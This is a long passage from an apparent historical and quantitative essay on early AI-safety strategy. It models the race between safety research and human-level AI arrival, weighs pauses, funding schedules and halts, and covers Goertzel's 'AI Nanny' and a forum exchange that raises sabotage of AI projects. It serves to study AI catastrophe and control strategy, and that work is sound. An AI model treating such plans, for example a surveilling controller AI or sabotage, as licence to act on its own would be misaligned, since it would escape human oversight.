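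The invented example shows why the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Twenty safety researchers who start at once finish in 22 years. If they first spend ten years recruiting until there are 200 of them, they need 23 years: ten to recruit, twelve for the chain and one for the remaining work. But if three of the twenty work through the chain while the other seventeen recruit, only two years of the chain are left when the field reaches 200, and the work is finished after 10 + 2 + 1 = 13 years. That is sooner than under either pure strategy, and soon enough even if human-level AI takes only 14 years. It assumes that three people can work through the chain as fast as twenty, which is roughly what it means for the work to be serial. A few people should therefore start early on whatever is really serial, while the rest can build the field.

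Ord supported some early research for other reasons. It might show whether the danger was real, give the subject academic standing, or keep supporters interested in a movement that would otherwise be very abstract. MIRI's reasons were similar. In Hurford's thread, a MIRI staff member, evidently Muehlhauser, said that building the movement and learning more were still the best things to do about AI risk. He defended mathematical research partly because many of the best people lost interest without it, and because MIRI would learn from it how hard Friendly AI research was.

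Shulman asked Yudkowsky whether he would rather have ten clever people trying to build a Friendly AI from 1960 to 1980, or a billion dollars, a large movement and several research teams starting in 1990. Yudkowsky said he would rather have both. The first option illustrates the weakness of starting too early, since its two hundred person-years of work would have come long before anyone knew what advanced AI would look like. But whether 2013 was more like 1960 or 1990 depends on when advanced AI arrives.

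### Dividing money between MIRI and CFAR

MIRI's people seem to have let the expected date guide at least one practical decision, how to divide resources between MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). In 2013, Yudkowsky offered to delete the years 2035 and 2080 from his draft of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. A reader objected, recalling that Yudkowsky had said the date affected this division, and thought he should set out the calculation somewhere for others to check. The reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, was "Fair point. We're still struggling to express things verbally, but yeah."

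That concedes the reader's point and leaves the claim about resources undisputed. It includes no sums and no indication of which way an earlier date would move the money. Yudkowsky remarked that he would have put nearly everything into CFAR if he had shared Shulman's median, which implies that a later date favors spending more on training people and less on research.

But when he explained in Hurford's thread why he had put CFAR first for a while, he didn't mention the arrival date. He said that teaching rationality brought more resources to Friendly AI, that CFAR was just starting and would later support itself, and that MIRI might not survive without it. He also said that if a community of rational altruists had existed in 1996, it would have "shaved ten years off the timeline". He saw CFAR partly as a way to shorten research time, and he meant to switch back to MIRI once CFAR was running.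 The date seems to have mattered to the split, but it was one reason among several, and outsiders couldn't tell how much it counted.

### How well supported any figure was

Yudkowsky's preference for 2055 over 2035 suggests how long he expected the research to take. In 2013, those dates were 42 and 22 years away. If he had thought the research needed ten years, he could have been fairly content with 2035, and if he had thought it needed a century, 2055 would hardly have helped. The extra twenty years are worth most to someone who thinks there is a good chance that the research takes between about two and four decades. This fits Shulman's premise about a small group solving the problems "over a few decades". MIRI therefore probably expected the research to take a few decades, but the inference is rough because Yudkowsky was also very unsure when AI would arrive.

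That figure had much weaker support than the arrival dates, which were themselves poorly supported. Müller and Bostrom could at least report how many people they had asked and how many had replied. Estimates of research time rested on the impressions of a few people who were judging their own project and had not finished listing its problems. By Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight, research time was also harder to forecast, because Yudkowsky said Friendly AI needed more insight. Anyone who compares research time with the arrival dates can only try a range of values, from perhaps ten years to well over fifty, and see which of them give the strategy a reasonable chance.

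## The race between research and AI's arrival, with numbers

The research-first strategy's chance of success is at most the probability that the research time, S, is shorter than the time until human-level AI arrives, T. Both times are uncertain, so estimating that probability requires a probability distribution for each. None of the early writers published such a calculation. The model below, including every value for S, is an illustration of what their strategy implied, and nobody at MIRI or FHI endorsed its numbers.

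### A curve for the arrival date

The combined median answers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within 9 years of early 2013, a 50% chance within 27 years and a 90% chance within 62 years. A lognormal curve, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fits these answers fairly well. It needs only a median, here 27 years, and a log-spread, which is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the arrival time T. The 10% answer implies a log-spread of 0.86 and the 90% answer implies 0.65, so 0.75 is a reasonable compromise. With that value, about two thirds of the probability falls between 13 and 57 years.

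The compromise makes the strategy look slightly better than it should, because it gives AI a 7% chance of arriving within nine years, while the survey gave 10%. The survey's average dates, 2036, 2081 and 2183, would make the strategy look much better still, giving a twenty-year programme a better than 90% chance of finishing before AI arrived. But a few very late answers can raise an average a lot, so the medians are the better guide.

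### How long a plan could take

Suppose safety research needs exactly 20 years. The logarithm of 27/20 is 0.30, or 0.40 standard deviations on this curve, so the research has about a 66% chance of finishing in time. The coin-toss forecast with a uniform prior from 1956 gives 74%. If the median of T is 10 years and the log-spread stays the same, the chance falls to 18%.

The survey's estimates limit a plan's chance of finishing before AI arrives, even without a fitted curve. If there is a 10% chance of AI within nine years, a plan that needs more than nine years has at most a 90% chance of finishing in time. A plan that needs more than 27 years has at most an even chance, and one that needs more than 62 years has at most a 10% chance. More money or better researchers raise these limits only if they shorten the plan.

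If Ord's decade of movement-building came first and the research still took 20 years, the fitted curve would imply a 44% chance of finishing before AI arrives, down from 66% if the research started right away. The decade improves the odds only if the larger field can then finish the research in less than ten years.

Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, argues that forecasters should lead with the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, since the stakes are too high to plan around the median. He wants that year to be the deadline for a treaty banning superintelligent AI. That deadline is too strict for a research programme, because a plan with an 80% chance of finishing before AGI arrives may still be the best one available.

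### When both times are uncertain

Nobody in 2013 knew that S was 20 years. A more realistic curve for S has a median of 20 and a log-spread of 0.5, which puts about two thirds of the probability between 12 and 33 years. If S and T are independent, the logarithm of T/S also follows a bell curve, and the probability that research finishes first is

P(S < T) = Φ( ln(median of T / median of S) / √(0.75² + 0.5²) )

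where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below z. With a median T of 27 years the result is 63%, and with a median T of 10 years it is 22%. Uncertainty about S pulls both figures towards 50%. It hurts the plan when the plan is ahead, because research may overrun, and helps when the plan is behind, because research may turn out to be easy.

By the same formula, research has a 54% chance of finishing first under Yudkowsky's median of 2035 and a 91% chance under Shulman's median of 2080. Moving the median from 2035 to 2055, the change Yudkowsky said he would welcome, raises the chance to 79%. These figures assume that both men's forecasts had the log-spread fitted to the survey, though neither man said so.

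Some forecasters who estimated the race directly were much more pessimistic. In *Will the control problem be solved*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 212 people gave a median probability of 1% and a mean of 4.5% that someone would solve the control problem before "weak" AGI existed. To get 1% from the formula, the median of S has to be about eight times the median of T. The question makes the race harder to win, since weak AGI is a lower bar than human-level AI and "solved" may be a higher bar than good enough to use. Even so, few of these forecasters can have believed anything close to 63%.

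### Delay or faster research

The table shows what happens to the 63% and the 22% when either the research or the arrival date changes.

| Change | Median T of 27 years | Median T of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 22% |
| Median of S falls from 20 to 10 years | 86% | 50% |
| Median of T moves five years later | 70% | 37% |
| Every possible arrival date moves five years later | 73% | 36% |

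Halving the research time raises the chance that research finishes before AI arrives by 23 percentage points on the long timeline and 28 on the short one. A shorter timeline lowers that chance but doesn't make faster research less useful, so research still matters when AI is close, as well as delay.

A five-year delay is worth more when timelines are short, but how much more depends on how it changes the arrival dates. If the median moves five years later and the log-spread stays the same, the whole curve stretches, and the gain roughly doubles, from 7 points on the long timeline to 15 on the short one. The stretch delays an arrival 16 years away by eight years on the short timeline but only three on the long one. A pause that adds exactly five years to every date is a better model of a moratorium, and its value rises only from 10 points to 14.

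In this model, a five-year pause is worth exactly as much as research that finishes five years sooner, because only the gap between S and T matters. The choice between campaigning for a pause and funding researchers therefore depends on which would gain years more easily, and the model doesn't include that. If the research is largely serial, as Yudkowsky believed, most of the years have to come from delaying T, and in 2013 nobody in the community knew how to do that.

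Delaying AI by a given number of years also requires a proportionally larger slowdown when the timeline is short. Five more years lengthens a 27-year wait by 19% and a 10-year wait by 50%. Cutting capability research doesn't delay AI's arrival in proportion to the cut. In the scenario in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an AI company halves the share of its computing power used for capability research, from 50% to 25%, but reaches the final milestone only about four months later, in 22.1 months instead of 18. The company's total computing power keeps growing, so the slower company has more of it when it reaches the later stages.

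Delay helps most when the race is close. If the median of S were 5 years, the research would already have a 97% chance of finishing first under the long timeline, so delay could add at most 3 points. If the median of S were 100 years, the chance would be 7%, and moving the median of T five years later would add only about 3 points. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, found a similar pattern in a different model of how long to wait before launching a superintelligence. Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, and the best delay is longest when progress is fairly slow but still useful. Even then, it is usually under ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and progress is slow.

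His waits are short partly because he counts only the interests of people alive now, who go on dying of ordinary causes during a delay. If superintelligence would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately gives them a longer expected life than never launching it, as long as the risk of annihilation is below 97%. He leaves the interests of future generations, which were central to the early-2010s case for caution, for later work. The race model has the opposite gap because it leaves out the harm of waiting.

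### What a pause buys

The model assumes that safety research continues at its normal pace during a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines this assumption for a company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. It covers the period from when an AI fully automates software engineering to when AI dominates top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are judgments from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, and Gan doesn't present them as his own estimates.

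In Gan's scenario, the effect of a pause depends on how the company uses the freed computing power. If all of it goes to customers, safety knowledge grows at half its usual rate, because the company still learns from watching its deployed models. If capability research stops and its share goes to safety, knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. A one-year pause could therefore produce as much safety knowledge as six months to a little over two years of ordinary safety research.

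Gan also assumes diminishing returns, which supports the early writers' belief that resources are a poor substitute for time. Moving all of the company's computing power into safety multiplies the safety share by 20 but speeds up learning only 2.74 times. Even at that speed, bringing the final model under his risk limit takes at least 17.2 months.

The safest plan he describes puts safety work first. The company spends all its computing power on safety for a year while capability stands still, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so staying on that path takes only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. Under this plan, the chance of catastrophe is 8% even when safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as Gan's central assumption.

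If research is less than 0.57 times as productive, no plan can stay within the risk limit without arriving more than a year late. Nobody has measured this productivity. Gan's result is similar to the race model's. In both, a year's delay can help a great deal, but only if the research is good enough to use it.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula treats S and T as independent, but they probably aren't. A breakthrough in understanding intelligence could shorten both, and general difficulty could lengthen both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, the probability rises slightly in the long case, from 63% to 67%, and falls in the short case, from 22% to 15%. The correlation makes the ratio of S to T vary less, so the side expected to finish later is less likely to finish first.

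Racing has a worse effect because it can move both medians in the wrong direction. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race gives safety researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability. Competition also shifts human and AI labour from safety to capability. Suppose a race shortens the median of T from 27 years to 20 and lengthens the median of S from 20 to 25. The chance of finishing the research in time falls from 63% to 40%. If the race had moved only the arrival date, the chance would have been 50%.

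Safety research can also speed up AI, as Wei Dai feared MIRI's work on decision theory might. Work that takes five years off S and brings AI three years nearer is as good as a two-year pause. It does harm only if it brings AI nearer by more years than it takes off S. In 2013, neither side of the argument over MIRI's work estimated either number.

AI tools are the main reason to think that S shrinks as T approaches. If they made safety research six times as fast in the last year before human-level AI, researchers would gain five extra years of work, and the odds would rise to 73% and 36%, the same as with a five-year pause. Two years at that speed would add ten. Shulman and Karnofsky hoped for roughly this. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group, argues that if human-level AI arrives late, the final steps towards it will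 probably be slower, which would give people longer to use AI labour. If that is right, the tools help most on the long timeline, where the research already had better odds.

The calculation doesn't need research to "finish", which may look like its weakest assumption because safety could improve by degrees and never reach an end. The curve for S can also be read as the chance that an AI is safe if people build it after a given number of years of research, and the result then depends on the curve's shape. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to AGI, this chance starts near zero and climbs towards certainty with diminishing returns. Suppose a curve of that shape reaches 50% after 20 years. The chance of a safe AI is then 61% on the long timeline, almost the same as before, but 33% instead of 22% on the short one, because the first few years of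 research already add a good deal of safety. A five-year pause adds 6 points on the long timeline and 11 on the short.

If research lowers risk at a constant rate, another year of delay is worth the same whether AI is near or far. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, a course project from 2022, starts from a 50% risk of catastrophe and subtracts one percentage point for each year of research, so the problem is solved in about 50 years. AI in 27 years would carry a 23% risk, and AI in 10 years a 40% risk. The project's rule is to delay AI as long as the risk from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, grows by less than one point a year. The claim that short timelines make delay more valuable therefore depends on research having a period when extra years reduce risk the most. Such a period seems likely for a problem that requires long chains of theory, but nobody has shown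 that it exists.

### Planning for early and late arrival together

A person with limited time can also choose which arrival date to prepare for. Cotton-Barratt compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. He reasoned that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total effort, so an extra hour counts for less when more people will work on the problem. The value of an hour is then the probability of the scenario times the relevance of today's work to it, divided by the total effort the problem will receive.

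Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at FHI for estimates. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that total effort on the later problem would be ten times as large. Multiplying the three makes an hour spent on the early scenario about 3.3 times as valuable as an hour spent on the later one. In a second model, where today's work attracts more work later, an hour on the later scenario is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two, and took the result as weak support for more work on early arrival.

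His colleagues' ratio of 0.22 is well below what the expert survey implied. The fitted curve gives AI a 34% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 55% chance in the following 50, a ratio of 0.62. With that ratio, Cotton-Barratt's models make the early scenario about nine times as valuable in the first model and almost twice as valuable in the second. People at FHI seem to have expected AI later than FHI's own survey indicated, and the difference was enough to change the answer to this question.

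The published model closest to the race between S and T is by Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. For each year, they multiply the probability that AGI arrives that year by the probability that it goes well given the research and influence funders have bought by then, and add up the results. They then search for the spending schedule with the highest total. The arrival dates are an input, so funders in the model can prepare for AGI but cannot postpone it.

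If the median estimate for AI's arrival is 2030 and the safety problem is hard, the best schedule is to spend about 35% of the community's money each year during the 2020s. If the median is 2050, the best rate is only about 5 or 6%. The community was spending at most 3%. A warning shortly before AI arrives improves the outcome by 36 to 56% if money has been saved for last-minute work.

Their other inputs matter at least as much as the dates. In another model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year even on an aggressive timeline, and its author says the model is not correct. In both models, though, shorter timelines favor faster spending.

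Forethought adds that whether a person should focus on an early or late scenario depends on what they can contribute. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It argues that people who can do direct safety work now probably have the most influence if the date is early, while funders have the most if it is around 2035, because it takes time to turn money into trained researchers. It also estimates that a future without an AI takeover is 30 to 50% more valuable if automation comes by 2035 than if it comes by 2027, so a researcher would need to reduce the risk by that much more in the early scenario to make it the better one to focus on.

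Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, extended the earlier model to a funder who is almost certain of the wrong timeline. If the funder expects medium timelines when short ones are correct, fixing the belief and changing the spending to match improves the outcome by 40%, compared with 20% for the opposite mistake. These figures depend on Cook's guesses for the other inputs, but they favour preparing early when the date is uncertain.

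## Whether the strategy would have survived shorter timelines in 2011

In 2011, a timeline of 10 to 15 years meant human-level AI between 2021 and 2026. Some people in or near the community expected it about that early, or had in the past, and acted on that belief. None of them concluded that AI development should stop. This is weaker support for the research-first strategy than it may seem, because most of these people were trying to build the AI themselves, and their reasons for carrying on would not have persuaded someone who was only afraid of it.

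### A plan to build it by 2010

The Singularity Institute began with the earliest dates. On 1 January 2000, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, for a self-improving AI that would make itself smarter than any human. Yudkowsky stressed that he was describing how to change the future, not forecasting it. In his email announcing the plan, he said that open-source AI development would start an AI industry along the way.

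A year later someone asked why his expected date had moved closer. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, answered that he no longer pictured a distant project involving the whole human race, because he had worked out how to build AI himself on a network of ordinary computers. Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, asked where the project plans, funding and staff were. According to Timelines Wiki, the institute began work in July 2001 on Flare, a programming language for AI development, and cancelled it in 2003.

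A very early date had therefore made the institute hurry to build, though not at first in response to dangerous AI. When Yudkowsky set the 2010 target, he wanted the Singularity to come soon because he thought it would be good. Timelines Wiki dates his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003.

People on the same mailing lists did raise the idea of waiting. In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, a 2001 exchange, one poster sided with Bill Joy, the computer scientist who had argued in *Wired* for giving up some dangerous technologies. The poster thought even a small chance of global disaster was reason enough to "just hold the horses until we're ready". The reply was that nobody can remove every such risk, so the aim should be to minimize the total risk, and that it would be better to have Friendly AI before advanced nanotechnology than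 after. On this view, halting AI is also dangerous because the other technologies keep advancing.

The institute's book-length treatment of Friendly AI, also from 2001, marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and selective support for safer projects with a plus. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin called the institute's neglect of politics a fundamental error. He quoted its prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable".

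The institute rejected both regulation and a halt when its own timelines were shortest, which suggests that its later preference for research didn't depend on AI being far off. But in 2001 it also expected to solve the safety problem quickly. Someone in 2011 who had come to expect AI sooner, but still thought the research would take decades, was in a much worse position than Yudkowsky believed he was in ten years earlier.

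### Shane Legg's nightmare

Shane Legg was much closer to that position. He had finished a doctorate on superintelligent machines in 2008, and the Singularity Institute had given him a prize. On Halloween 2009 he spoke to about fifty people in London at a meeting of UKH+, a transhumanist group. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes how the talk ended.

Legg expected that by the early 2020s desktop computers would do a thousand trillion calculations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks (an early form of deep learning), and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards. Many groups would then be working on brain-like designs, and the promising ones would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. Legg also expected that there would still be "no practical theory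 of Friendly AI", so the research would not be finished before advanced AI was built.

Wood considered two responses. One was to shift researchers from other kinds of AI into Friendly AI, which he thought would be very hard because they were working independently all over the world. The other was to look for reasons to believe that AI would take longer, which struck him as reckless given the progress he saw. He did not discuss a halt, but the difficulty he saw in redirecting researchers would also apply to stopping them. He finished by asking for someone who could give his group a good talk on Friendly AI.

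That December, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI and 2028 as the mean of his distribution, with a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Shulman asked in the comments how he could be so sure of an 18-year window when other capable people, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg said he hoped Tenenbaum was right, but the few people he knew who followed neuroscience, AI and computing trends together gave dates similar to his. He admitted that this was probably a biased sample.

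When Kruel interviewed him in 2011, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He had held the 2028 estimate for a long time, later telling TIME that he first made it more than two decades before the magazine's profile of him. He also told Kruel that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He did not know how likely it was that humans would die out within about a year of human-level AI, but suggested "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

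Legg had already proposed a response in August 2009, in a post that *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* reproduces in part. He wrote that the Singularity Institute seemed to think building AI was so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct system, could succeed. He thought that betting on "one horse" meant almost certain failure. He wanted a kind of venture capital firm that would back several teams, drop the ones that stalled and develop general safety ideas in the background. Once a team made serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible. In 2010 he joined those building AI by co-founding the London company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

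Among his contemporaries, Legg is the best evidence that expecting AI soon and fearing it did not lead to calls for a halt. This evidence is limited because Kruel asked about dates, dangers, funding and public awareness, but never about whether anyone should stop. Legg's belief that he could see roughly how to build AI also led him both to expect it early and to want to build it. People who expected AI within 15 years and had no such project of their own are much harder to find in the record.

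In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), Vernor Vinge, who had no laboratory, kept to his 1993 statement that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He still thought it the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, which suggests he did not want to prevent it.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, who ran the AI company Novamente and worked on OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build general AI, wanted to go faster. In *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010), he responded to people who asked whether he needed something like a Manhattan Project. He said the minimum for reasonably fast progress would be a modest team, as it had been for five years. The same month, in an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he attacked what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", which he defined as the belief that anyone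 who succeeded in building advanced AI would very probably end the human race against its will. Someone who rejects that belief has little reason to stop building AI, whether timelines are long or short.

Yet a year later, Goertzel (2011) argued in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* that people should consider building an AI somewhat smarter than themselves to delay the creation of more powerful AI. He compared the gap in intelligence to the one between humans and apes. The AI would have access to worldwide surveillance systems and control a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its work, helping to abolish disease and scarcity, and not doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence, and within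 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. In the meantime, people could work out what kind of Singularity they wanted.

Goertzel based this proposal on five premises: nobody could practicably halt technological progress; small groups would be able to do more and more damage with less skill and money; governments would become less and less able to watch for it; a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could be trusted to launch a good Singularity; and a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. The first premise explains why he proposed such a strange plan. Like people who favour a halt, he wanted more time, but he didn't believe that governments could provide it. If the United States stopped developing AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, he wrote, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity rather than follow its example.

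Muehlhauser and Salamon replied in their 2012 chapter that a safe Nanny might require solving the same problems as Friendly AI. Goertzel had already dismissed the stronger objection that the Nanny would be harder than Friendly AI. He thought keeping an AI's goals stable while it radically rewrote itself raised deep philosophical problems, whereas the Nanny was "merely" an enormous engineering job.

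The Nanny avoids radical self-modification, which Yudkowsky estimated was the source of most of the work on Friendly AI. If a Nanny stayed at a fixed level, much of that work might be unnecessary. But its builders would still have to specify its goals correctly, and several of those goals are as hard to write down as anything in Friendly AI. To avoid actions that a majority would oppose if they knew about them, the machine has to predict what billions of people would think about events that haven't happened. Goertzel admitted that this was a tough problem without a perfect solution. He relied on another goal, that the Nanny be open to the possibility that it had misunderstood its goals, but it could misunderstand that goal too. He answered only "Oops" when he imagined someone asking what would happen if people discovered a fatal flaw just after switching the Nanny on.

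The dates are an even bigger problem for someone with short timelines. Goertzel thought people could have a Nanny in "a couple decades" if they put their minds to it, and he cited the small poll from the 2009 AGI conference as evidence that human-level AI was feasible in that time. Anyone who expected dangerous AI in 10 to 15 years would expect the Nanny to arrive too late. One reader of the article complained that while Goertzel was working out how to build a Nanny, someone else would be building an ordinary AI. A group able to build a mildly superhuman machine in time would already be leading the race it was trying to stop.

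The proposal got some academic attention. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, the version for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, presented the Nanny as one way the human reluctance that Chalmers expected could delay a Singularity. Goertzel accepted there that people might use the Nanny to postpone the Singularity forever.

### Research or a halt

Someone who adopted shorter AI timelines in 2011 had three separate decisions to reconsider: whether to do research or work toward a halt in AI development, which research to do, and how much effort to spend.

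The standard argument against seeking a halt was that it couldn't be done, and shorter timelines would not have made it possible. In 2011 the people who wanted safe AI numbered a few dozen at most, and they had no working system to point to. Legg told TIME that many people found talk of AI arriving soon "completely bonkers". He had also noticed in 2009 that most of the researchers he knew who were working on general AI didn't mention it in their papers, for fear that colleagues would call them cranks. With experts unwilling to discuss the work openly, governments were not going to halt it.

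That argument treats a halt as either possible or impossible. If the chance was small but above zero, AI's expected arrival date matters. In the race model, a twenty-year halt raises the research's chance of finishing first by about 57 percentage points when the median arrival is ten years away, and by about 30 when it is 27 years away. A campaign with the same chance of winning a halt in both cases is therefore almost twice as valuable on the shorter timeline. But if having less time to organise cuts that chance by more than half, the campaign is worth less than it would be on the longer timeline.

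If the community in 2011 could have created a 1% chance of such a halt, that would have added a little over half a percentage point on the short timeline, about as much as finishing the research four months sooner. It isn't obvious whether a few dozen people could more easily have gained the four months or the 1% chance, and nobody in the community seems to have asked. They were confident that a halt was hopeless and may have been right, but that doesn't settle the comparison, because on a short timeline the research was close to hopeless too.

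Shorter timelines might also have directly changed the chance of a halt. Goertzel expected that the cooperation his AI Nanny needed would become much easier once the dangers were more apparent to world leaders. *Will AGI surprise the world?* predicted that policy-makers and funders would start to respond once prestigious scientists publicly said that AI might be only two to six decades away, as they had responded to damage from CFCs in the late 1970s and to global warming in the late 1980s. The post contrasted this with a gloomier projection, in which the same tiny group worries about Friendly AI as before, and the scientists who come to expect superintelligence handle the idea no better than those who already did.

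The CFC case is encouraging, but it also shows how long such a response takes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, roughly ten years after they first began to act, and they were dealing with a few manufacturers who could develop substitutes. With ten years left in 2011, politicians would have had to start almost immediately. They would have done so only if AI had looked near to them, and someone who privately expected it by 2023 couldn't count on that, because deep learning's first famous successes were still to come. For most of the remaining time, the danger would have been close but hard to see, which would have made a treaty hard to negotiate.

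When a danger becomes visible, governments and companies can respond by racing. Legg told Kruel that awareness of AI risk was too low but that raising it was "a double edged sword", because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. Goertzel made a similar point about China and Russia. Whether the nearness of advanced AI makes a halt easier or harder probably depends on whether people first see a disaster, which gives them a reason to cooperate, or a profitable machine, which gives them a reason to build a better one.

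Members of LessWrong discussed this question around 2012, just after the company Vicarious raised $15 million to work on AI. The opening post, *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, described a scenario in which this led to $450 million of similar projects over ten years, with about a third of the money paying for 1,500 person-years of basic research. The writer admitted to "being very scared" that AI might already be possible with that much work. One commenter thought 1,500 person-years was too little to matter, since people had already put perhaps 150,000 into AI and were adding at least 10,000 a year.

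The discussion covered several measures that went further than research but stopped short of a halt. Programmers with many other job offers could refuse to work on unsafe projects, campaigners could make those projects a public relations disaster for the companies involved, and volunteers could help a careful open-source team win. Someone asked how close AI would have to be before sabotage made sense. Another replied that it was hard to imagine knowing in advance that a particular project would succeed when thousands of ambitious ones had failed. A third warned that it would be a catastrophe for the community if anyone linked to it hindered any research at all. That warning helps explain why people so rarely discussed a halt in public. Much of the reluctance was about reputation, because the group was small and needed academics to take it seriously.

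### Which research

Expecting AI sooner most clearly affects the choice of research. MIRI's turn to mathematics in 2013 was a bet on theory that would take a long time to mature, and a programme that needs twenty years does not suit someone who is sure that AI will arrive in ten. In 2009 one of Wood's readers worried, much as Wei Dai did later, that people could create Friendly AI only once they understood how to build AI at all.

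Legg also thought safety theory was premature. Kruel asked whether researchers should learn to make AI provably friendly before trying to build it. Legg called this a chicken and egg problem, because nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so abstract analysis of its safety would be "very shaky". In keeping with this view, his 2009 plan was for safety researchers to learn the designs that were succeeding and do most of their work on the one that pulled ahead.

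The plan fits a short timeline only if people can add safety late. Yudkowsky thought they couldn't. If he was right, someone who expected AI early would get almost nothing from either kind of research, because theory would finish too late and work on the leading design would start too late. The remaining options would be to delay AI or to join the builders early enough to influence the design. Both are far from what the institute was doing in 2011. For such a person, the most important disagreement may have been between Yudkowsky and Legg over whether safety could be added late, which an expert poll on dates couldn't resolve.

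Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, thought it unlikely that anyone would find a way to guarantee Friendliness, and looked instead for ways to make a good outcome more likely. They denied that the only options left were throttling AI or plunging recklessly into the unknown. Their goal is a natural one when time is short, since a partial improvement that is ready when AGI arrives is more useful than a proof that comes ten years later. But it would hardly have reassured someone who believed, as Yudkowsky did, that nearly correct values could still lead to disaster.

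Long-term theory is defensible even for people who expect AI early. Almost no one is certain of the date, and a researcher who can do nothing useful if AI comes in ten years should plan for the possibility that it comes later. If Legg's three answers to Kruel lie on a lognormal curve, he was giving about a 40% chance that AI would take more than twenty years from 2011. On the last day of that year he described his forecast as a lognormal curve with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025, which implies only about a 26% chance. A twenty-year programme with one chance in three or four of finishing in time is still worth funding, particularly when hardly anyone is working on the problem.

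The defence fails if something useful can be done for the worlds where AI arrives early. Under Legg's dates, most of the probability is on those worlds, and, as Cotton-Barratt argued, an hour of work counts for more in them. The defence also weakens as a person becomes more certain of early AI. Someone who was 90% sure of AI by 2026 and still worked on twenty-year theory would be planning for the remaining 10%. That is reasonable if they have no other way to help, but people who enjoy theory will easily believe they have none.

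### How much effort, and how soon

Many of the arguments for building up the field don't depend on when advanced AI arrives. So few people worked on AI safety in 2011 that each additional person made a large difference to any plan. Even a campaign to halt AI development would have needed respected experts who could explain the danger to governments. A field that started growing in 2011 would have been bigger by 2021 and bigger still by 2041.

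The kind of growth that makes sense depends on when AI is expected. A student recruited in the first year of a degree in 2011 would probably have finished a doctorate around 2020, a year before the start of the 10-to-15-year window. A working AI researcher persuaded in 2011 could have contributed within months. Spending years on training and on the general quality of people's reasoning makes sense if AI is expected around 2040, but if it had been expected around 2023, funding the Center for Applied Rationality would have been hard to justify compared with hiring from universities and technology companies.

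It is less clear that more money would have helped. Legg told Kruel that society should spend much more on AI risk, but added that spending alone was unlikely to achieve much and might make things worse. He thought the main obstacle was cultural, and expected serious study of the risks to stay on the fringe until people began to believe that human-level AI could arrive in their lifetimes. If he was right, a person in 2011 who expected human-level AI by 2023 would have done the most good by persuading AI researchers that the date was plausible, which is cheaper than a research institute but also riskier.

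The risk was that outreach would encourage people to build advanced AI. Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested in Vicarious, and Thiel had been a key donor to the Singularity Institute since 2006. The institute's annual Singularity Summit brought together people who feared advanced AI and people who hoped to make it. If advanced AI was decades away, a few million dollars for a company like Vicarious would probably have made little difference by the time it arrived. Someone who expected it in ten years would have had to weigh the harm from such funding against the benefits of the talks that helped to raise it.

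## How strategies changed as expected dates moved closer

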